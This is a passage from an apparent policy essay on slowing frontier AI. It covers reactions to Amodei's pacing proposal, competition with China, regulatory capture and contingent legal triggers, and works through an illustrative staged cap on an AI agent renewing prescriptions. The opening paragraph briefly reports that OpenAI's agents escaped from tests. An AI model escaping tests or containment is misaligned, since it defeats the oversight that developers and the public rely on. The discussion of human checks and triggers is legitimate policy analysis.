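The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed Amodei's September proposal within hours, according to Parekh. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, and Washington then called it a hoax. Trump has promised not to "stifle" AI and wants companies to police themselves. OpenAI did pause training twice on its own, but only after its agents had escaped from tests. Trump's opposition makes a federal limit on AI's pace unlikely for now, though Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing.

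Sacks has also refused to support an antitrust waiver. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a pact to hold back new models could look like such an agreement. Caution about a waiver is reasonable, because executives allowed to discuss training schedules could easily start discussing prices. But companies don't need a waiver to slow down alone or to obey a law that imposes the same wait on all of them.

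Slowing down when rivals don't may cost companies less than they fear. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the training delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, especially of how investors would react to a delay that lost the company customers.

### Competition with China

Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By Lifland's estimates, a 60–90 day wait would use up two to five months of that lead. Larsen and Dean's cap could use up all of it if Chinese companies kept up their pace.

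Lifland and colleagues argue that a slower American frontier would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power. He considers this more important than a lead of a few months, because computing power increasingly substitutes for researchers as AI takes over more research. This advantage depends on export controls that keep advanced chips out of China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

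These replies work for delays of a few months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which no American lead could cover, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, and his November essay praises the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing to report incidents.

Competition with China is a weaker objection to limits on use. If the United States restricted AI agents in its hospitals, the limit would apply equally to Chinese and American agents. American patients might wait longer for the benefits, but Chinese developers would gain no advantage in the American market.

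### Capture and emergency powers

Rules that require expensive audits can protect large companies from smaller rivals. To address this, Amodei proposes covering only companies at or near the frontier. A cap on research could even help smaller companies. Suppose a leader has ten times a small rival's computing power and both spend 64% of it on capabilities research. If a rule capped only the leader's share at 15%, its computing advantage in that research would shrink from tenfold to a little over twofold. The leaders would therefore have good reason to lobby for a looser cap or one that covered every company.

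A government could also misuse the power to slow AI, such as by holding up a company that had criticised it. Lifland and colleagues concede that the risk ceiling is especially vulnerable to "government malice", because risk estimates are subjective. The order that took Fable 5 offline shows how quickly officials can act without publishing their evidence. Amodei would let the government block training and releases, but only through a defined process that rules out "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, though he also thinks the government should have the power to block training and releases.

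Deciding in advance what will trigger a restriction is a partial safeguard. Schrepel recommends building monitoring, triggers and powers of revision into a law from the start, and lawmakers can also include contingent provisions, which take effect only if a stated condition is met. Texas did this when it freed electricity retailers from price controls once rivals had won 40% of the market. A banking law could similarly require human approval of large payments if AI agents' mistakes cost customers more than a set amount. Officials couldn't invent a different reason during a crisis, and a court could check whether losses had passed the limit.

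Contingent provisions also avoid the wait for a new law. The EU took eight months to pass one when it postponed its high-risk rules. But lawmakers have to choose the right measurement years in advance. The first draft of the AI Act did not provide for systems like ChatGPT, and Germany's solar formula left out the cost of panels. Contingent provisions therefore suit familiar harms that somebody already counts, and an agency will still need some discretion to deal with other harms.

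### An illustration: agents that renew prescriptions

The following example rule uses invented numbers. Suppose clinics want an AI agent to renew repeat prescriptions without a person checking each one. The health authority first finds that staff renewals lead to 2 reports of harm for every 100,000 renewals. These reports come from pharmacists, who don't work for the agent's maker. The authority then caps the agent's renewals and sets a trigger for each step.

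| Step | Renewals allowed each month | Reports expected if the agent is as safe as staff | Trigger | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if harm rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 4 | 9 | 47 months | 6.5 months |
| 2 | 400,000 | 8 | 15 | 58 months | 4.4 months |
| 3 | 1.6 million | 32 | 45 | 58 months | 1.5 months |

The delays assume that clinics use the full allowance. If they use less, the authority lowers the trigger to match.

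When reports reach the trigger, the agent keeps working but a person must approve every renewal. It can work alone again after four weeks in which staff correct it no more often than they did in trials. If inspectors find a fault, the company must also repair it, and the repair must pass tests, before the agent can work alone. A death that inspectors trace to the software also brings back human approval, regardless of the number of reports that month.

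The agent moves up a step after six months if it passes two tests:

- **Safety:** reports are no more than 25% above the expected total, which means at most 30 at step 1. An agent as safe as staff would pass about 90% of the time. One that was 50% more dangerous would pass 18% of the time, and one that was twice as dangerous less than 1%.
- **Readiness:** the authority switches the agent off for a day, without warning, at 50 clinics chosen at random. At least 45 must still handle all their urgent renewals that day.

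The rule expires after three years unless the legislature renews it.

In a quiet year, the agent starts in January, and pharmacists file 23 reports by the end of June. 47 clinics cope in the drill, so step 2 begins in July. Pharmacists file another 46 reports by December, below the limit of 60, and the clinics pass the drill again. The agent reaches step 3 the following January, with eight times its original allowance.

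In October, at step 2, a television news story about dangerous AI prescriptions sets off a false alarm. Pharmacists report cases they would normally have ignored, and the total reaches 17. In November staff check all 400,000 renewals, which takes about 6,700 hours at a minute each. They correct 800, or 0.2%, the same share as in trials. The authority plants some wrong renewals to make sure that staff are really checking. Inspectors find no common fault, and the agent works alone again in December. The clinics lose a month's convenience, but patients still get their prescriptions.

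**A real rise in harm.** In March, at step 3, a software update makes harmful renewals 50% more common. Pharmacists file 43 reports that month, two short of the trigger. They file 51 in April, which passes the trigger, so staff start checking again in May, by which time pharmacists have filed about 30 more reports than usual. Staff soon find themselves correcting the agent 50% more often than before, and inspectors trace the problem to the update. The company withdraws the update, and the agent works alone again once the repair has passed its tests.

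On average, the rule would detect such a rise more than four times as fast at step 3 as at step 1. But detection would come after about 23 extra reports of harm, compared with 13 at step 1, because many more patients would be using the agent. The authority could do better by having staff continuously check a random 5% of renewals. At step 3, staff would normally make 160 corrections a month. In March they would have made about 240, a rise that chance would almost never produce, and they would have noticed it within weeks. This check would take about 1,300 hours a month.

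Parts of the rule have good precedents. California gave self-driving cars more freedom in stages, and it returned Cruise to testing with a safety driver when its cars proved unsafe. Austin's school bus cameras showed the value of reports from people outside the company. Under accelerated drug approval, companies were slow to finish promised trials once their drugs were on sale, which is a reason to test readiness before each expansion. Texas set a fixed date for its price controls to end even if the condition for lifting them was never met. Like the speed limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the cap rises only with the regulator's own evidence, but this rule can also tighten.

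The numerical trigger has much less support. The FDA's monitoring system never obliges it to act, and California's DMV publishes no number of incidents that would lead to a restriction. Germany's formula worked automatically, but it counted solar panels instead of harm. None of the three fields has a tested example of the readiness drill either, though the Waymo cars that stalled during San Francisco's power cut show why one would be useful.

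The rule would also be easy to evade. A busy doctor could paste a patient's record into a general-purpose chatbot and sign whatever renewal it produced. Those renewals would not count towards the cap or the agent's total. If staff did this often, the authority would unknowingly be comparing the agent with another AI system.
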